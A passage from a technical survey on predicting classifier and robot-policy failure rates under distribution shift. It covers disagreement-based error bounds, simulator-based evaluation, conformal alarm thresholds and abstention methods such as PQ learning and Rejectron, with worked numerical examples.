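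The scatter is a useful warning because a developer can see it without labels. But even if the agreements fall close to a line, accuracy may not follow the same line. Models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes. If none of them has learned about ambulances, they may all choose the same wrong action, and their high agreement would suggest high accuracy. The match between the two lines is also specific to neural networks. Baek and colleagues found that the lines differed for other kinds of model, such as random forests.

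The method needs at least three models, but they can be copies of one network saved at different stages of training. With such copies, the average error was 2.2 points on a newly collected version of CIFAR-10 and 3.6 points on a newly collected version of ImageNet.

### An upper bound from disagreement

ATC and agreement-on-the-line both give a best guess, which may be too low. Rosenfeld and Garg instead look for an upper bound on a classifier's error rate. They define the disagreement discrepancy between two classifiers, *h* and *h′*, as the share of new cases on which they disagree minus the share of familiar cases on which they disagree:

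Δ(*h*, *h′*) = disagreement in the new setting − disagreement in the familiar setting.

If *h′* is the true labelling rule, *h* is wrong whenever it disagrees with *h′*. The error rate of *h* in the new setting is therefore its error rate in the familiar setting plus its discrepancy with the true rule. Nobody knows the true rule in the new setting, so the method trains a substitute, the critic, to agree with *h* on familiar cases and disagree with it as often as possible on new ones. The bound assumes that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the true rule's.

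If the critic could be any rule, it could agree with the classifier on every warehouse case and disagree on every hospital case, as in World 2, and the bound would be useless. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore apply their principle about "reasonably simple" rules by allowing only critics that are linear functions of the classifier's internal features or of its logits.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 8% of familiar cases, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of familiar cases and 25% of new ones. The discrepancy is 22 points, so the bound is 30% plus a margin for sampling error. With *n_A* familiar cases, *n_B* new ones and an allowed chance δ of an unlucky sample, the margin is

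√[(*n_A* + 4*n_B*) log(1/δ) / (2*n_A* *n_B*)].

For 10,000 cases of each kind and δ = 1%, this is 3.4 points, and the bound is 33.4%.

Rosenfeld and Garg compared the bound with earlier estimates on 11 image datasets. The table leaves out classifiers trained to use features that look alike in both settings.

| Method | Average gap from the true error rate | Shifts where the true rate was no higher than predicted | Average gap where it was higher |
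|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% | 11.8 points |
| ATC | 6.7 points | 30% | 8.4 points |
| Bound, using logits | 15.0 points | 99% | 0.1 points |
| The same, without the sampling margin | 8.3 points | 76% | 7.2 points |

ATC was the most accurate of these on average, but it underestimated the error rate for 70% of shifts. The earlier methods' underestimates grew as the true error rate rose, so they were least reliable where classifiers failed most. The bound almost never fell below the true error rate, but it was usually much too high. With critics that used the full set of internal features, it never fell below the true error rate on any shift, but the average gap between the two increased to 28.1 points.

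The assumption is predictably weak when training has made the classifier represent the two settings similarly. A critic based on the classifier's own features then can't easily agree with the classifier in one setting and disagree with it in the other, even if the true error rate is high. For classifiers trained this way, the logit bound held on only 75% of shifts.

*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) identifies a further problem in how the method trains the critic. The critic only has to prefer one other class to disagree with the classifier, but the original training formula compares the classifier's answer with the average of all the other classes. The paper proves that with more than two classes, this can produce a critic that disagrees too little, even with unlimited data, which makes the bound too low. Its replacement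 formula penalizes only the probability the critic gives to the classifier's answer. That formula found the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model.

With either formula, the bounds failed at more than the guaranteed maximum rate when δ was small. Some of the extra failures may be because the tests included classifiers trained to make the two settings look alike.

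### Predicting robot failures from edited images

A robot developer may not even have images of the new setting. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboART, a system that creates them by editing the images a robot sees at the start of a task in a familiar scene. Each edit follows an instruction such as "add a person close to the table". A vision-language model then chooses the best of four edited versions or rejects them all.

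RoboART then uses the same matching step as ATC, but with novelty in place of low confidence. It measures novelty as an image's distance from familiar images in the robot policy's internal features. If the policy fails 35% of the time in familiar scenes, RoboART sets a threshold that flags about 35% of familiar images. The share of edited images above the threshold is the predicted failure rate for the changed scene. This assumes that novelty and failure increase together, although the two are only loosely related in individual cases.

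The researchers tested two policies for grasping objects, which each succeeded about 65% of the time in familiar conditions. They made 12 real changes to the scene, including coloured lighting, new backgrounds, distracting objects and a different table height. In more than 500 trials, the average gap between predicted and measured success rates was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The rank correlations between predicted and measured success were 0.8 and 0.7.

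Majumdar and colleagues describe these gaps as roughly within the noise of measuring each success rate from about 20 trials. That noise alone would produce an average gap of at most nine points, so it could explain most of the smaller gap but less than half of the larger one. The gaps were no smaller when real photographs of the changed scenes replaced the edited images, at 20 and 21 points. Better image editing might therefore help less than a better way of predicting failure from novelty, though the test with real photographs used only a fifth as many images.

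RoboART examines only the start of each task. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) instead uses a video model to simulate whole attempts, each eight seconds long. The video model generates what the robot's cameras would show after each movement, the policy responds to these images, and people judge whether the simulated attempt succeeds.

The team checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that distracting objects would hurt performance the least, a new background would hurt it more, and having to pick up an unfamiliar object would hurt it the most. Predicted and real success rates correlated at 0.86, but the predicted rates were too low.

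Correlation does not measure this kind of bias. If every predicted success rate were half the true one, the correlation would still be 1. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 across eight policies, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 across six, but these figures mainly support comparisons between policies.

Other video models have overestimated success rather than underestimated it. In *DreamTrue* (2026), standard models showed robots completing grasps that had actually failed. A line fitted to their predictions puts a true success rate of 10% at about 18%. DreamTrue's training method reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points, measured against a physics simulator rather than real robots. *WorldGym* (2025) found that its video model greatly overestimated success when random noise made a policy's movements unfamiliar. A developer therefore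 can't assume that a simulator's bias will have the same direction or size in a new setting.

### Correcting a simulator with real runs

Real runs can measure the bias. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine many simulated runs with a few real ones in a method called SureSim. It tests a policy in *n* randomly chosen real environments, in simulated copies of them and in *N* further simulated environments. If *Y_i* is the real score in environment *i* and *f_i* is the simulated score, the estimate is

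(1/*n*) Σ_{*i*=1…*n*} (*Y_i* − *f_i*) + (1/(*n* + *N*)) Σ_{*i*=1…*n*+*N*} *f_i*.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated environments. Developers also test it in real versions of 50 of these, where it succeeds 60% of the time, compared with 78% in simulation. The simulator is 18 points too optimistic on these 50, so the corrected estimate of the robot's real success rate is 80% − 18 points = 62%. The correction comes entirely from the real runs. The estimate is two points above the real result of 60% because the simulations suggest that the 50 environments were slightly harder than average.

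More simulations can't remove the uncertainty in the correction. Even with unlimited simulations, the estimate has variance Var(*Y* − *f*)/*n*, compared with Var(*Y*)/*n* for real runs alone. If real and simulated scores have the same variance and correlation ρ, using simulations multiplies the variance of the estimate by 2(1 − ρ). Simulation then helps only if ρ is above 0.5, and a correlation of 0.75 would halve the number of real runs needed for the same precision.

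Badithela and colleagues tested a policy trained only to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate. They gave it 60 other real objects, each in five positions, and up to 700 further objects in simulation. Scores included partial credit, for example for a successful grasp without a successful release. Adding the simulated tests narrowed the 90% confidence interval for the average score from 18.7 to 16.0 points. Reaching that width with real tests alone would have taken over 25% more effort. For a second policy, the correlation between real and simulated scores was about −0.05 in one set of tests, and simulation did not help.

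The guarantee requires the real environments to be a random sample of those where the robot will work. Runs in a warehouse correct the simulator's bias only for the warehouse, so a hospital would still need its own labelled runs, though SureSim can reduce how many. The additional simulated environments must also come from the same distribution, which was only roughly true in these experiments because the extra objects came from a separate collection.

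### Comparing settings, choosing tests and approving deployment

Comparing settings requires the least accuracy from these estimates, because a bias that affects all settings equally doesn't change their order. RoboART predicted that changing the table height would harm one policy's performance far more than having a person stand nearby. In real trials, changing the height by a few centimetres cut the policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while having a person nearby made little difference.

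Such predictions can also show where to test or collect more data. Majumdar and colleagues gathered about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions where RoboART predicted the worst performance. Training on these demonstrations raised success in those conditions by a factor of two to seven. The researchers did not compare this with training on demonstrations from randomly chosen conditions, so it is unclear how much the predictions helped.

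Simulated attempts can also reveal specific hazards. In the Gemini Robotics Team's simulator, a robot told to close a laptop did so without first removing a pair of scissors. The real robot did the same when the team recreated the scene with props. A false warning leads to an unnecessary test, but a setting that wrongly looks safe may never be tested, so it makes sense to run some real tests in settings chosen at random. These tests may also expose causes of failure that images can't show, such as an object that is heavier than it looks.

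Approving deployment requires much more precision. If a hospital will accept failures in at most 1% of deliveries, a prediction that is typically wrong by 10 points can't show that the robot meets this limit. Even 60 independent real deliveries without a failure would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of almost 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 such deliveries in a row, drawn at random from the robot's future work there.

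## What does a calibrated alarm threshold guarantee in a new setting?

A calibrated alarm threshold can guarantee a limit on false alarms or on missed failures, but only while new rollouts resemble the ones that developers used to set it. In a new setting, either rate can rise severalfold. Several methods restore part of the guarantee, but each needs overlapping data, a known limit on how much the rollouts have shifted, or outcomes from the new setting, and developers may not have these.

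Many robot failure detectors set their thresholds by conformal prediction, which uses past scores to choose a threshold with a stated error rate. The method works with any failure score, even a poor one. Its main assumption is exchangeability, which means that shuffling past and new cases would not change their joint probability.

### Setting a threshold by rank

Suppose the delivery robot has 19 successful warehouse rollouts that its failure predictor did not train on, and its developers want false alarms on at most 10% of successes. They record the highest failure score in each rollout, sort the 19 scores and take the 18th smallest as the threshold. The alarm sounds when a score exceeds the threshold.

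If one more successful rollout is exchangeable with the other 19, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20 among the 20 scores. It exceeds the threshold only if at least 18 of the other scores are lower, so its rank must be 19 or 20. The chance of this is 2/20, or 10%, and ties can only make it smaller.

With *n* calibration rollouts and a target of α, the threshold is the *k*th smallest score, where

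*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. If *k* is larger than *n*, the rule can meet the target only by never raising an alarm. A 10% target therefore requires at least nine successes, and a 1% target requires 99.

The extra 1 in the formula matters for small samples. If the threshold is the ninth smallest of ten scores, a new success exceeds it 2/11, or 18%, of the time, rather than 10%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) describes a detector that omits this correction, so the paper treats the detector's stated error rate as approximate.

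### Thresholds that change during a rollout

Huang and colleagues use a single threshold of this kind for ActProbe. SAFE's threshold changes from step to step because normal scores also change during a rollout. Developers can't set each step's threshold separately to allow a 10% false alarm rate, because if the steps were independent, 88% of successful 20-step rollouts would trigger at least one alarm.

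Functional conformal prediction avoids this problem by reducing each rollout to one number. In its simplest form, it has four steps:

1. Divide the successful calibration rollouts into two groups.
2. Calculate the average score μ_*t* at each step *t* in one group.
3. For each rollout in the other group, find the largest amount by which its score exceeds μ_*t* at any step.
4. Apply the rank rule to these amounts to get a margin *b*, and use μ_*t* + *b* as the threshold at step *t*.

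If the average scores at three steps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and the margin is 0.15, the thresholds are 0.25, 0.35 and 0.55. A rollout with scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 triggers an alarm at the second step, although its score is higher at the third. A successful rollout triggers an alarm only if its largest excess is above *b*, so the 10% limit applies to the whole rollout. *SAFE* also lets the margin vary over time.

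The monitor FIPER raises an alarm only when two scores exceed their thresholds together. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* points out that this combined alarm satisfies the same limit on false alarms as each score alone. Its actual false-alarm rate may be much lower.

### What the false-alarm limit leaves out

The 10% limit applies to the average false-alarm rate over possible sets of calibration rollouts, but the developers have only one set. If rollouts are independent, 42% of sets of 19 produce a threshold with a true false-alarm rate above 10%, and 8% produce one with a rate above 20%. The standard deviation of the true rate is 6.5 percentage points with 19 calibration rollouts and 2.1 with 199.

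The guarantee also doesn't limit how many failures the predictor misses. A predictor that gives every rollout a random score satisfies the guarantee but misses about 90% of failures.

An alarm at α = 0.1 does not mean that failure is 90% likely. *SAFE* describes such an alarm as declaring a failure with "nominal confidence" of 1 − α, which is easy to misread that way. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rollouts fail, and the detector catches half of them while raising false alarms on 10% of successes. It produces 25 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so 79% of its alarms are false.

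### Calibrating on failures

Developers can limit missed failures by applying the rank argument to failed rollouts instead. With 19 failed rollouts, they set the threshold at the second-lowest score, and the alarm sounds for any score at or above it. If a new failure is exchangeable with these 19, the alarm misses it only when its score is one of the two lowest of the 20, which again has a 10% chance.

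Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) developed this approach for robots and driver warnings in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. To limit the share of missed failures to ε, their slightly more cautious rule needs more than 1/ε − 1 failures, or more than 19 for a 5% limit. They recommend about 30, because too few failures lead to many false alarms. They prove that a rule based only on the order of the scores must have a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (1 + *M*)ε, where *M* is the number of failures. With nine failures and a 5% limit on misses, that minimum is 50%.

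For comparison, Luo and colleagues' formula requires about 600 failures to show with 95% confidence that one particular threshold meets a 5% limit. A more exact calculation requires only 59 independent failures. If the threshold is the lowest of their scores, there is a 95% chance that it misses at most 5% of future failures, though such a low threshold may cause many false alarms.

Failures can take many rollouts to collect. A robot that fails on 2% of deliveries needs about 1,500 rollouts to produce 30 failures, but only about 20 to produce 19 successes. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) reduces the number of failures needed by using the same 25 unsafe quadcopter flights to build the predictor and to calibrate it. The lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1/26, or 3.8%. A random forest that had to reserve ten of those flights for calibration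 could guarantee no lower than 1/11, or 9.1%. Adding safe flights reduced false alarms without weakening the guarantee.

Luo and colleagues tested a driver-warning system that predicts whether another vehicle will come too close. With 50 to 70 dangerous examples from one driving dataset, it kept misses within the guaranteed limit and false alarms well below 1%. On a simulated grasping task, a 5% limit on misses led to false alarms on 11% of successful grasps, and raising the limit to 10% reduced this to 4%. When they replaced the predictor's scores with random numbers, the limit on misses still held, but the false-alarm rate was between 90% and 95%.

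This guarantee doesn't depend on how common failures are, because it uses only failed cases. If failures became ten times as frequent but kept the same distribution of scores, the limit on misses would still hold. The limit on false alarms also holds as long as the distribution of scores for successes stays the same.

However, the guarantee applies to each new case separately, so misses can still occur together. Luo and colleagues note that this matters more to a company with a large fleet than to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision.

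### A guarantee for one trained predictor

Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, provide a guarantee that holds with high probability for the training data that developers actually have. Their method learns a probability distribution over predictors and draws a predictor from it for use. With probability at least 1 − δ over training sets, the expected error satisfies

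expected error ≤ training error + √[(*KL* + log(2√*N*/δ)) / (2*N*)].

*N* is the number of training environments, and *KL* measures how far training has moved the distribution from a starting point chosen without using those environments. With *N* = 10,000, δ = 1% and *KL* = 10, the second term adds 3.2 percentage points.

"Error" here combines missed failures and false alarms, so it can be low even if the predictor is useless. In an example from the paper, when at least 87.5% of cases are successes, the predictor with the lowest overall error never predicts failure. Farid and colleagues therefore derive separate bounds for missed failures and false alarms.

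The method was tested on a drone that had to avoid obstacles, with 10,000 simulated environments used to choose the method's starting point and another 10,000 to calculate the bound. With randomly placed obstacles, the drone crashed in 25.3% of environments. The bound on the predictor's overall error was 12.8%, and its measured error was 10.1%. With additional obstacles hidden behind others, the drone crashed in 51.4% of environments, the bound was 15.4%, and the measured error was 12.5%.

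In 30 real flights, the predictor caught all 11 failures and gave three false alarms. Eleven failures are too few to show that misses are rare, since this result is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 24% at 95% confidence.

The theorem from Farid and colleagues assumes that test environments come from the same distribution as the training environments, even though they call the test environments novel. A new arrangement of obstacles from the same random process satisfies this assumption, but a different building may not. They leave such shifts to future work. Bounds calculated in a simulator don't strictly apply to real flights or grasps either. In one of three tests with a real robot arm grasping mugs, the predictor was wrong in 13.3% of trials, slightly above its bound of 13.0%. They suggest that the small number of trials and differences between simulated and real camera images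 could explain this.

### How the guarantees lapse in a new task

The rank argument no longer holds if successful rollouts tend to score higher in the new setting than in the old one. A new success is then more likely to rank 19th or 20th than to take any other position.

Suppose that in the warehouse the scores of successes follow one bell curve and those of failures another, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. With plenty of calibration data, a 10% limit on false alarms gives a threshold of 0.43. The table applies this threshold to two invented hospitals.

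| | Warehouse | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of successes | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Average score of failures | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| False alarms, as a share of successes | 10% | 39% | 10% |
| Missed failures, as a share of failures | 4% | 4% | 41% |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

In hospital 1, unfamiliar corridors might raise the scores of successful deliveries and almost quadruple the false alarms. In hospital 2, the robot might fail in a way that the predictor hardly recognizes. Misses would then become about ten times as common, but the limit on false alarms would still hold exactly, so staff who checked only false alarms would notice nothing wrong. The AUROC would remain fairly high in both hospitals, so good ranking doesn't show that the threshold still works.

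Experiments on held-out tasks give mixed results. *SAFE* calibrates its thresholds on labelled tasks and applies them to others. The false-alarm rate was close to the target on two benchmarks but above it on three, including the real robot. None of the competing methods met the target consistently either. The results in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) are more encouraging, because successful rollouts had similar score profiles on labelled and held-out tasks. This similarity makes an increase in false alarms less likely, but it does not rule out more misses, as hospital 2 shows.

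The guarantee can also fail when the task stays the same. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists worn hardware, drifting sensors, changes in the surroundings and different operator behaviour as reasons calibrated limits don't strictly hold in use.

Part of the difficulty with new tasks comes from counting many rollouts of the same few tasks as separate evidence. Luo and colleagues avoid a similar problem by sampling only one trajectory from each driving scene, because trajectories within a scene are correlated. Robot developers could likewise calibrate on one successful rollout from each of several tasks that the predictor did not train on. If those tasks and the new one were random draws from the same pool, the rank argument would apply to the new task. But ten calibration tasks could not guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/11, or 9.1%,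 however many rollouts each task had. The guarantee would also apply only to the average over tasks, so the false-alarm rate on a particular task could be much higher.

### Reweighting the calibration rollouts

If the mix of situations changes but the distribution of scores in each kind of situation does not, developers can give more weight to calibration rollouts that resemble the new setting. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduces this method, called weighted conformal prediction. Each rollout has the weight *w*(*x*) = *p_B*(*x*) / *p_A*(*x*), the probability of its situation *x* in the new setting divided by its probability in the old one.

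The new case also has a weight. Its score for a complete successful rollout is still unknown, so the method treats that score as infinitely high, as the formula in *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) shows. The threshold is the lowest score for which the cases at or below it hold at least 90% of the total weight.

In the earlier corridor example, crowded rollouts have a weight of 6 and open ones a weight of 0.44. Suppose there are 20 successful calibration rollouts, 18 in open corridors and two in crowded ones. Their weights add up to about 20. A new rollout in a crowded corridor adds 6, which is 23% of the new total. The calibration scores then account for only 77% of the weight, less than the 90% needed for a finite threshold, so the threshold is infinite. The method therefore meets its false-alarm guarantee in crowded corridors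 by never raising an alarm there.

With the same mix of corridors, a finite threshold there would require about 54 calibration successes, compared with nine when the setting does not change. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes this effect as a smaller effective sample, which a common rule of thumb estimates as (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*². By that estimate, the 20 rollouts in the example are equivalent to only about five.

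As with failure rates, weighting can't help where the two settings don't overlap. The method also requires the ratio *w*(*x*), which developers usually have to estimate from unlabelled data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, derives the guarantee by assuming that the ratio is known and that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Slippery hospital floors could change that relation.

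### Allowing for a bounded shift

Robust methods assume that the new setting differs from the old one by at most a stated amount, and set a threshold that works for any shift within that limit. If no event's probability among successful rollouts can change by more than ρ, a threshold calibrated for a false-alarm rate of α has a rate of at most α + ρ in the new setting. To keep false alarms at or below 10% when ρ is 5%, developers can calibrate for 5%. If ρ is 10% or more, as at hospital 1, where it is 38%, they can't get this guarantee while allowing any false alarms in the original setting.

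Developers with more specific knowledge can set a less cautious threshold. If they know that the scores of successes will rise by at most 0.10, they can raise the threshold from 0.43 to 0.53. This limits false alarms in hospital 1 to 10%, but increases missed failures from 4% to 24%. Most of this increase occurs even if the shift never happens, because failures with scores between 0.43 and 0.53 still go undetected.

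A single threshold can't always limit both false alarms and misses. Limiting false alarms to 10% in hospital 1 requires a threshold of at least 0.53, while limiting misses to 10% in hospital 2 requires one no higher than 0.32. No threshold meets both limits, so developers who can't tell which hospital they face can't guarantee both. Unlabelled data won't provide the bound on the shift either.

### Adjusting the threshold after deployment

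Adaptive methods use outcomes from the new setting to correct the threshold as the robot works. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, update it after each successful rollout:

new threshold = old threshold + η(*F* − α).

*F* is 1 if the rollout triggered a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and η controls the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.05 and α = 10%, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and each success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These changes cancel out when one in ten successes triggers an alarm.

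The method limits false alarms without assuming exchangeability because the threshold's net change is bounded. After *n* successes, that change equals η times the difference between the actual number of false alarms and the target number, α*n*. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the net change can't exceed 1 + η. The false-alarm rate is therefore within (1 + η)/(η*n*) of the target. With η = 0.05, this is 21 percentage points after 100 successes and about two after 1,000.

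In hospital 1, the threshold has to rise by 0.10, and only two false alarms beyond the target are needed to raise it that far. But in the worst case, a change of setting could cause 21 extra false alarms. In hospital 2, the method doesn't reduce the misses, because successes have the same scores as before and failures don't affect the threshold.

The method also depends on learning how every rollout would have ended. If an alarm stops the robot, nobody finds out whether it would have succeeded. Counting only uninterrupted successes would make every update lower the threshold, causing more and more alarms. In their drone tests, Farid and colleagues repeated each stopped flight without the predictor to see how it would end, but a hospital could rarely repeat a robot's delivery.

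Jadhav and colleagues found that false alarms stayed near the 10% target in simulation, except when lighting and objects changed together. Moving a threshold can't improve how well the predictor ranks failures above successes, so they also refit its last layer after every rollout, using both successes and failures. They tested this on 434 recorded rollouts of four robot policies, in which the task changed without warning and a separately fine-tuned version of the policy took over. After the change, AUROC within each task averaged 0.54 for the original predictor and 0.66 for the updated one. Even 0.66 is low for an alarm. If the scores of successes and failures followed two equally wide bell curves, a threshold with 10% false alarms would catch about 24% of failures.

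## Can a system stay safe by abstaining wherever its feedback does not reach?

A system can guarantee few errors in a new setting, even after a very large shift, by abstaining on cases where its feedback doesn't determine the correct label. It can't also guarantee that it will act often, and in the worst case it abstains on everything. The error guarantee assumes that one rule from a known class gives the correct label in both the old and new settings. It is useful only where abstaining is safe or someone can take over.

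### Acting only where every rule agrees

The simplest approach is to keep every rule that fits the labels and act only where they all make the same prediction. In the earlier example of a robot that stops in time only below some cut-off speed, the labels show that the cut-off is between 1.0 and 1.2 metres per second. The remaining rules all make the same predictions outside this range, so the system makes no errors there, and it abstains within the range.

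How often the system abstains depends on the speeds of the trips. Suppose 99 labelled trips and one new trip come from the same source. The new trip falls in the gap only if it is the fastest success or the slowest failure of all 100, which has a 2% chance. In a hospital where 70% of trips have speeds between 1.0 and 1.2, the system would still make no errors, but it would abstain on that 70%.

In 2008, Li, Littman and Walsh introduced "knows what it knows" learning, in which the learner must be accurate whenever it answers and receives the correct label whenever it abstains. The aim is to limit the number of abstentions. If the robot measures speed to the nearest centimetre per second, the gap contains 19 untested speeds, so the robot abstains at most 19 times. If speed can take any value, an unlucky sequence of trips can keep producing new speeds inside the gap, so the number of abstentions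 has no limit.

Requiring every rule to agree can fail even without a shift. Suppose the robot fails only within one band of speeds, perhaps because its load starts to sway, and all its labelled trips succeeded. The band could be very narrow and lie between any two tested speeds, so for every untested speed, some remaining rule predicts failure. The system therefore abstains at every untested speed, even in the warehouse. Kalai and Kanade (2021) warn of this problem in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*.

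### PQ learning

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, avoid the problem by allowing a few errors. Their framework, PQ learning, takes its name from the distribution *P* of the labelled cases and the distribution *Q* of the new ones. The learner receives labelled cases from *P* and unlabelled cases from *Q*. It returns a classifier *h* and a set *S* of cases on which to use it, and abstains outside *S*. If *f* is the true rule, then with probability at least 1 − δ the result must satisfy

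Pr_{*x*∼*P*}[*x* ∉ *S*] + Pr_{*x*∼*Q*}[*h*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*) and *x* ∈ *S*] ≤ ε.

The first term is the abstention rate in the old setting, and the second is the error rate in the new one.

Suppose the robot with the swaying load has 1,000 labelled warehouse trips, all successful, and developers know the speeds of 1,000 planned hospital trips. Wherever more than 20 hospital trips fall between two neighbouring tested speeds, the system can abstain on those trips. It predicts success on the rest. The band of failures has to fit between two neighbouring tested speeds, so the system misses at most 20 failures, or 2% of trips. If hospital speeds are distributed like warehouse speeds, more than 20 hospital trips are very unlikely to fall in one gap, and the system almost never abstains. If 300 hospital trips fall in one gap, it abstains on all 300. The system needs the hospital speeds, even without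 labels, to determine which gaps contain too many trips.

The error limit is a share of all new cases, including those where the system abstains. If the system acts on only 10% of hospital cases, a 5% limit would allow half of its actions to be based on wrong predictions.

### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works for any class of yes-or-no rules that isn't too complex:

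1. Choose a rule *h* that fits all the labelled cases.
2. Among the other rules that fit them, find the one that disagrees with *h* on the most new cases that the system still accepts.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of all the new cases, abstain wherever the two rules differ and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop and use *h* on everything that remains.

In the example with a single cut-off, suppose *h* puts the cut-off at 1.1 and ε is 5%. Of 1,000 hospital trips, 200 have speeds between 1.0 and 1.1, and 30 have speeds between 1.1 and 1.2. A cut-off at 1.0 also fits the labels and disagrees with *h* on the 200 trips, so Rejectron abstains on them. The remaining alternative that disagrees with *h* most is a cut-off just below 1.2, which differs on 30 trips, or 3%. This is less than ε, so Rejectron stops and uses *h* on those 30 trips. It abstains on 200 trips, compared with 230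 for the approach that requires every rule to agree, but up to 30 of its 800 predictions could be wrong.

The error limit holds because the true rule is always one of the candidates in step 2. If *h* accepted and misclassified more than 5% of the new cases, the true rule would disagree with it on those cases, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Each round removes more than 5% of the new cases, so there are fewer than 20 rounds. Rejectron never abstains on a labelled case, and with so few rounds it can't fit the labelled cases too closely, so it rarely abstains on other cases from the same source. The alternative rules resemble the critics that Rosenfeld and Garg train to bound an error rate, but Rejectron uses the disagreements to decide where to abstain.

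For *n* labelled cases and *n* new ones, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that both rates are at most

√(2*d* log₂(2*n*) / *n*) + log₂(1/δ) / *n*

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the class of rules is. It is 1 for a single cut-off and 1,001 for a linear rule over 1,000 features. With 10,000 cases of each kind and δ = 1%, the bound is 5.4% for the cut-off but over 100%, and therefore meaningless, for the linear rule. Halving the bound takes roughly four times as much data, and a lower bound in the paper shows that no other algorithm can avoid this for every class.

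### How often the system abstains

PQ learning can't put a fixed limit on abstentions in the new setting, because some new settings contain only cases that the labels leave open. It limits them relative to the statistical distance between *P* and *Q*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event:

abstention rate in *Q* ≤ abstention rate in *P* + statistical distance.

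The reason is that we can produce a case from *Q* by drawing one from *P* and changing it with probability equal to the statistical distance. The system abstains no more often than before on cases that stay the same, but it may abstain on every case that changes.

In the earlier corridor example, 10% of warehouse rollouts and 60% of hospital rollouts are in crowded corridors. If nothing else differs, the statistical distance between the two sites is 50%, so a system that abstains on 1% of warehouse cases abstains on at most 51% of hospital cases. The abstention rate also can't be more than six times as high in the hospital, because no situation is more than six times as common there. This second bound is much lower, at 6%.

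When the two settings have no cases in common, the statistical distance is 100% and the limit is useless, but the system may still act. If every hospital trip had a speed of 2.0 metres per second, far above the gap, Rejectron would never abstain, whereas a novelty detector would flag every trip. However, if the class includes every possible rule, as in the argument with two worlds, the labels provide no information about the hospital.

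Kalai and Kanade count abstentions as part of the total loss instead of limiting them separately. Each wrong prediction adds 1 and each abstention adds α, and their method chooses where to abstain to minimize the worst-case total loss over all rules that fit the labels. The average loss per case is then at most α times the statistical distance, plus 2*d* log₂(3*n*)/*n*. With α = 0.1, a distance of 50%, a single cut-off and 10,000 cases of each kind, this bound is 0.053, almost all of it from abstentions.

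### Inputs chosen by an adversary

The error limit holds even if an adversary knows the labelled cases, the classifier and the algorithm, and replaces any number of the new cases. The proof still works because it relies only on the true rule being one of the candidates, which the adversary's choices don't change. The abstention limit applies to the new cases as they were before the adversary replaced any, so the system rarely abstains on the ones the adversary left alone.

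A system that decides where to abstain before it sees any new cases can't offer this protection, because an adversary who finds a single accepted error can repeat it thousands of times. Goldwasser and colleagues tested such an attack on classifiers of handwritten letters. For each of eight letters, they took one misclassified image and made 3,000 copies, each with a tiny change to a single pixel. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain using only its training data, failed on these copies. A simplified relative of Rejectron learned to tell the new images from the training images, and could reject most of the copies while still accepting most ordinary letters.

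The system needs a batch of new cases before it decides which to accept, so the defence suits a content filter that checks its decisions once a day better than a robot that must act immediately. If the adversary can change the inputs again after the system has fixed *S*, the guarantee no longer applies.

PQ learning still assumes that the true rule belongs to a known class and stays the same, so it does not protect against changes such as the slippery hospital floor. Small departures from this assumption matter too. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of cases in each setting, no method can guarantee that the error rate in the new setting and the abstention rate in the old one will both stay below √(η/8). If η is 2%, that limit is 5%.

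### Rejecting a whole test set

In a related framework, testable learning with distribution shift, an algorithm accepts or rejects all the new cases together. If it accepts them, its classifier must have a low error rate on them, and if there has been no shift, it must accept them. This suits a decision about whether to deploy a system at all, but one unfamiliar group of cases can lead the algorithm to reject all the familiar cases too.

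Early methods rejected new data after very small shifts because they compared averages of the features and of their products, which a few extreme values can change a lot. For example, if 10,000 measurements have an average square of 1, replacing ten of them with values of 100 raises that average to about 11, although only 0.1% of the data has changed. The method in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) instead removes regions that consist almost entirely of outliers. Its tests accept shifts up to a size proportional to the permitted error, provided the training data follow a standard distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction.

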